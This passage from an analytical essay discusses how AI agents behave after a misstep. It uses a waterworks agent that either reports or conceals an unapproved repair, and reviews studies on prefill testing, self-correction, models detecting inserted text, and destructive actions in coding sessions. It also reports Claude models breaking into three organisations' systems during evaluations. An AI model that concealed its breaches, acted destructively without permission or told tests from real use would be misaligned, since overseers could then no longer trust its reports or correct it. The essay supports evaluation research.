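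The theorem requires each agent to learn to predict the course of play, which it does if it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and initially rules out nothing that can actually happen. Each agent must also eventually respond almost optimally to its predictions along the actual course of play. Kang excludes certain games, including rock-paper-scissors.

The proof depends on the restriction to the actual course of events. Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that an agent often cannot both learn and respond optimally on every possible continuation. Norman avoided this problem in 2022 by requiring accurate predictions and good responses only along the path that play takes, and Kang takes the same approach.

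Suppose two companies share a pumping station, and each company's agent decides every day whether to maintain its half. Both always do. The first agent might believe that if it ever skipped a day, the second would stop maintaining its half forever, when in fact the second would continue as usual. The first agent's predictions are right every day, so nothing corrects this belief. Kang notes that such disagreements can persist at histories that are never reached. The theorem compares the agents' play with an equilibrium only by the sequences of events that each produces. The equilibrium may therefore include a punishment that neither agent would carry out, and it needn't match what either agent would do after its own lapse.

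Kang also considers agents that sample one strategy for the other player from their beliefs and respond optimally to it. He thinks these agents model language models better than exact maximizers do, but he needs a stronger assumption for them. Their beliefs must eventually settle on strategies that would give them the same payoff as the true one for *every* plan they could adopt, including plans that break the pattern. At the pumping station, the assumption fails if the first agent considers it possible both that the other would retaliate and that it would not, because endless maintenance never reveals which is true. Kang's simulations satisfy the assumption because they use small menus of strategies, and observed play eventually rules out every wrong one.

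### Exploration, varied starts and other agents' data

The simplest remedy is to make the agent explore. If training forces it to proceed in at least 1% of episodes, the gradient for x at r = 0.5 and q = 0.5 can't fall below 0.005, ten times its value when the agent proceeds in one episode in a thousand. The agent loses 0.03 per task, because proceeding is then worth 0 on average instead of 3. This loss is easily acceptable in a simulator, but at a real waterworks exploration would mean making unapproved repairs on purpose. Exploration also becomes much less effective in longer sequences. A history that requires two separate departures, each with probability 1%, occurs only once in ten thousand episodes.

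Alternatively, the designer can start some training episodes just after an unapproved repair. Starting 1% of episodes there provides the same minimum gradient of 0.005 without making the agent proceed, so it can keep its habit of asking. However, the designer has to decide which histories matter and construct them. KataGo's developers could set up any board position and still missed variations that an attacker soon found. A learned policy may also behave differently if it can tell that somebody wrote its transcript, which is also a problem in tests of language models.

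Software can search for the missing histories. In the alternating repair of KataGo, attackers did the searching, and training them took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes two other approaches. MAESTRO trains the agent on jointly chosen combinations of environment and opponent. MADRID looks for many different settings in which a finished policy fails, and is faster because it doesn't train an attacker. Finding a failure doesn't fix it, but the designer then knows where to start the next training episodes.

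The designer might also train on records from other agents, which are called off-policy data. Suppose an older agent proceeded half the time, while the present one does so once in a thousand tasks. A common correction weights each action by the present agent's probability of taking it divided by the older agent's. The weight for Proceed is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the gradient for x becomes 0.5 × 0.002 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.0005, as before. The correction makes the old data represent the present agent's behavior, so histories that agent avoids again have little effect on training.

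Methods that estimate the value of each action separately, such as Q-learning, avoid this. They can learn from the records that Report is worth 1 and Conceal −1, however rarely the present agent proceeds. But the records must contain enough examples of both actions. In the earlier example of 1,000 waterworks, ten agents made unapproved repairs and three of them concealed the repairs. If half of such repairs are audited, there is a one in eight chance that none of those three was audited. The agent would then estimate that Conceal is worth 2 and learn to conceal.

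Even with plenty of data, an agent that learns from payoffs learns whatever behavior the payoffs favor. At q = 0.1, concealing is worth 0.4 more than reporting, so the gradient for x at r = 0.5 is −0.1 times the frequency of visits. Starting more episodes after Proceed would then teach the agent to conceal faster than if the designer had not added them.

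## Tests of language models at histories they would not produce

A language model's only record of its past actions is the text it reads, which includes its own earlier words and the commands it gave to software. An experimenter can therefore write the model's part of the conversation herself. To find out what a maintenance agent built on such a model would do after making an unapproved repair, she can add the repair to its transcript and let it continue. Researchers call the inserted text a prefill.

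Testing a model at a history it would not produce avoids the problem that logs cannot show whether an agent that always asks would report or conceal a repair it made without asking. Most published tests use simpler missteps, such as a wrong sum or an odd word choice, which are easier to score than a concealed repair.

### Correcting its own errors and other people's

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct an error in their own text as readily as the same error in someone else's. In the simplest tasks, the question is, for example, what 1 + 1 is, and the answer "3" appears either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, with everything else unchanged. The harder tasks were 1,313 school math problems with planted reasoning errors and 448 solutions containing errors that language models had actually made.

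A model that corrects an error in the user's turn evidently has the information needed to correct it. Tsui's "self-correction blind spot" is the proportional drop in the model's accuracy when the error is in its own turn instead. If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases after a user's error and in 20% after its own, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80 = 75%. The average was 64.5% for 14 open-source models that answer without first reasoning at length, and the figure for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, was 41.4%.

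Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before they answer, had a small or negative blind spot, where negative means that they corrected their own errors more often than the user's. Reasoning also made a difference within a single model. After an error in its own turn, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time with reasoning off and 89.4% with it on.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Words such as "wait" and "however" often introduce a correction. The median example in several ordinary training datasets contained none of these words, while the medians in two datasets written by reasoning models were 30 and 170. A model trained on polished answers has seen few cases of a writer noticing a mistake halfway through. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could often correct themselves but didn't do so unprompted.

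The 64.5% comes from planted errors and doesn't estimate how often models miss their own errors in ordinary use. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so they had the knowledge to catch at least those the first time. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

An arithmetic error breaks no rule, and a model gains nothing by hiding one, but the result still suggests that an agent's advice about another agent's breach may not predict how it would handle its own. Suppose a designer shows the maintenance agent a transcript of another agent's unapproved repair and asks what the other agent should do. The maintenance agent could answer "report it" and still not report an unapproved repair of its own.

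### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A history can also contain many missteps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to short words. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

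Accuracy on the hundredth turn fell as the share of inserted errors rose. This happened even with large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were nearly perfect when all the earlier answers were right, so the length of the conversation does not explain their drop in accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that these models tend to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and that a text full of errors makes another error likely.

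It would be a mistake to assume, as backward induction does, that these models will choose well for the rest of the game after an error.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For other models, deleting the earlier turns from the input helped. This works for a running total but would suit the waterworks less well. An agent that disregards its earlier turns will not make a second unapproved repair just because it made a first, but it will not report the first one either.

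The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

### Training on examples of recovery

A designer can also train a model on histories that contain a misstep, paired with the right next action. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that ordinary safety training changes models' behavior little at such histories. They compared Llama 2 and Gemma models before and after safety training. At each position in a harmful answer, they measured how much the training had changed the model's probabilities for the next token. The change was greatest at the first few tokens, where a refusal would normally begin, and much smaller after that.

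Imitation and reinforcement learning both give a model little training in how to stop a harmful answer it has already begun. People rarely write demonstrations that begin such an answer and then stop, and a model that has learned to refuse from the first word rarely begins one during reinforcement learning.

Qi and colleagues then trained a Llama 2 chat model further on 256 examples, each made up of a harmful request, sometimes the beginning of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful, and its score on a general test of helpfulness fell only slightly. When they tested the model with the beginning of a harmful answer already written, the rate of harmful continuations dropped from about half to a few percent.

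These beginnings were no longer than those in the training examples. In other tests, which led to harmful answers by different routes, the reduction ranged from about half to nearly total. The gain therefore extended beyond the kind of history used in training, but unevenly.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found a similar effect from training in stages. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text averaged 9.0 across three models at positions 20 to 100 of an unsafe response, compared with 3.3 for a standard method. The 200 responses measured resembled the training data, so the result is not evidence about unfamiliar responses.

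Tsui provides better evidence of transfer. He trained a Llama 3.1 model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. Fewer than 2% of the examples were mathematical, yet the blind spot on his mostly mathematical tests shrank by 76%.

| Task | Blind spot before training | Blind spot after | Right answers after its own error | Right answers after a user's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple questions | 83% | 9% | 62% | 68% |
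| School math with planted errors | 97% | 35% | 36% | 56% |
| Solutions with real model errors | 89% | 21% | 23% | 30% |

The last two columns give the model's results after training. In the bottom row, the blind spot is fairly small, but the model still usually fails to reach the right answer because it does badly even when the error is the user's. Training led the model to apply more of its existing ability when the error was its own, but did not make it good at the problems.

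This transfer contrasts with attempts to repair the Go program KataGo, which learned to handle one kind of position and then lost to variations of it. Perhaps noticing a mistake is much the same in any subject, whereas each new Go position needs its own analysis. But correcting a sum is very different from reporting a breach of the rules, and neither Tsui nor Qi and colleagues tested whether a recovery-trained agent would report something it could benefit from hiding.

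Some evidence suggests that models' internal states contain information that their behavior doesn't reflect. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal state separates harmful from harmless responses more clearly as the response gets longer. The separation is easiest to detect when researchers insert, partway through the response, the marker that normally opens the model's turn. Recovery training may therefore only need to connect an existing signal to a different action.

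A model's ordinary conduct can improve without the model getting better at recovering from histories it would not produce. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model improved on its predecessor in most measures of alignment but became slightly more susceptible to prefills.

### Real sessions that went wrong

For its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic collected real internal coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive without explicit permission, such as deleting files or stopping running jobs. It cut each transcript just before the destructive action and had Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6 each choose one next action. Another language model then judged whether each chosen action was destructive.

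Both models chose a destructive action less than half the time, and Mythos Preview did so less often than Opus 4.6. The size of the difference depended heavily on which model the transcripts came from. Anthropic had included transcripts from both because a model might behave differently when it continues another model's work.

Anthropic concludes from the rates that destructive behavior is abnormal even in these situations. The test was severe because it used only points where something had already gone wrong. But it starts one step too early to show what a model does after a misstep. In the waterworks example, it would measure how often the agent proceeds, but not its later choice between Report and Conceal.

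For that choice, the card includes a comparison from a separate audit, in which another AI model led each Claude model through simulated situations. A judge scored the conversations for reckless use of tools and for deception. High scores on both meant that the model had done something destructive and had not fully disclosed it. No conversation with the final version of Mythos Preview scored high on both.

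This is encouraging, but the strength of the evidence depends on how often the model did something destructive. If there were only 20 such conversations, a model that conceals one destructive act in ten would still have a 12% chance of concealing none. An audit of this kind therefore gives less evidence about what a model does after behaving badly if the model rarely behaves badly.

The same card describes a test of how well models follow Anthropic's written principles, in which the investigating model could also insert text into the tested model's turn. The test included about 1,000 conversations with Mythos Preview, and in some of the low-scoring ones it continued a harmful output that the investigator had begun for it, instead of stopping. These examples alone do not show how often it does so.

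### Telling inserted words from its own

A model that detects that someone else wrote part of its transcript may respond as it would to a forged record. A designer testing how the model behaves after a mistake of its own would then get the wrong answer.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed Claude models a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and replaced the answer with a random word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word. Claude Opus 4.1 usually answered that it was an accident.

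Lindsey repeated the experiment with 50 pairs of sentences and words. This time, while the model was reading the sentence, he also added to its internal activity a pattern associated with the word he was about to insert. The model then became less likely to call the word an accident, and sometimes invented a reason for having chosen it. Adding the pattern after the inserted word had no similar effect. The model seems to check, at least partly, whether the word matches what it had been about to say. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable.

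Models can also react to inserted text without mentioning it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is low when a model is nearly certain of the next token and high when it spreads its probability over many. Entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text. When five models answered the same questions, each had the lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and clearest in those with about 70 billion. It did not appear in a model that had not yet had post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant.

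G. and Lindsey attribute part of this to surprise. After tokens to which the model assigned low probability, its later predictions become less certain. A model that continues somebody else's transcript may therefore choose unusual actions more often than it would after its own words. They also found that a model's explicit statements about whether text was its own rely on a different internal mechanism, so asking the model whether it detected an insertion is not enough to find out whether the insertion affected it.

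Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested how models react to words they did not write. They asked models harmless questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept the questions on which a model always gave the same answer. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's turn. They checked whether the model returned to its usual answer, and separately asked it whether someone else had written any of its words.

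Claude Opus 4.5 recognized the opposing text as foreign in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it appeared, and never called unaltered text foreign. With more explicit questions and instructions, it recognized up to 95% of one type of insertion. It often returned to its usual preference without calling the text foreign, or called the text foreign and then agreed with it anyway. Differences in style mostly affected whether models called the text foreign. Whether they returned to their usual answer depended mainly on whether the text contradicted their preference.

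The results were less clear for transcripts closer to those in safety tests. When asked, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the inserted turns that described seriously misaligned actions. It could have done so by recognizing that it had not written them, or by denying anything discreditable. To tell which, we would need to know how often it disowns misaligned actions that it really took. The researchers could not measure this because it is hard to get a model to produce such transcripts itself.

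Some evidence supports the second possibility. On transcripts of software tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to attribute work to themselves if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 attributed almost nothing to itself, not even most of its own successful work. Opus 4.5 sometimes based its answer on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in another model's messages, and removing the tags changed the results.

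To remove such clues, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues also gave 14 models the same conversations with some of the assistant's turns replaced. Several did much better than chance when asked which turns were foreign. When told only to continue, they almost never mentioned the replaced turns, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

If models correct other people's errors more readily than their own, as Tsui's results suggest, an agent that believes someone else made an inserted repair may be more likely to report it. The test would then overstate how often the agent reports its own slips. An agent's suspicion that it is being tested could have a similar effect. According to its system card, Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models.

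Inserting the repair spoils the test when the inserted text differs from what a real slip would leave, for instance in its style, its formatting or the reasoning before it. Otherwise, insertion makes no difference. Suppose a model chooses Proceed by a one-in-a-million accident of sampling. If an experimenter had inserted the same tokens at the same point, the transcript would be identical, and so would the model's action probabilities. The model would not have expected the action in either case, so it might disown even its own slip.

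An experimenter can limit these differences by letting the model write everything up to the decision and then changing only the action. The altered transcript should closely match one in which the model made a repair through the wrong tool call. It matches poorly if the model would have reasoned its way to proceeding, because it still contains the model's reasons for asking.

### Which histories the tests cover

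Suppose a model reports the unapproved repair in all 300 test transcripts. The designer could then be 95% confident that it conceals less than 1% of such repairs, but only if the transcripts are a random sample of those that real slips would produce. Such a sample is hard to get because a well-behaved agent rarely slips. A wrong tool call, a timeout and a repair inherited from another agent also leave different records, so the model might report the repair in every kind of case the designer thought of but conceal it in another.

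The designer also has to say in what sense the agent would not produce these histories. If the model samples from its full distribution, these histories are very unlikely but not impossible, and the designer can estimate their probability by running the model many times from the step before. In Anthropic's coding sessions, the models had taken the destructive actions, so their policies could evidently produce them. The actions were forbidden because nobody had given permission.

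The distinction between what a designer forbids and what an agent's own plan excludes matters for the break-ins of 2026. The news agency Anadolu reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Claude models had got into three real organizations' systems during misconfigured evaluations. In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations.

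Nobody had authorized the models to enter those systems, but entering them may still have been part of the models' own plans. A model may have intended from the start to break into whatever it could reach, perhaps believing that everything within reach was part of the exercise. What it did once inside would then also be part of its plan, and the records would be like those of the few waterworks agents that proceed without approval. We could learn little from them about agents that plan to ask.

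We would need evidence of the model's plan from before the break-in to treat such a break-in as a departure from it. Written reasoning in which the model decided to stay within the test network would be an example, but it would help only if the model usually acts on the decisions in its written reasoning.
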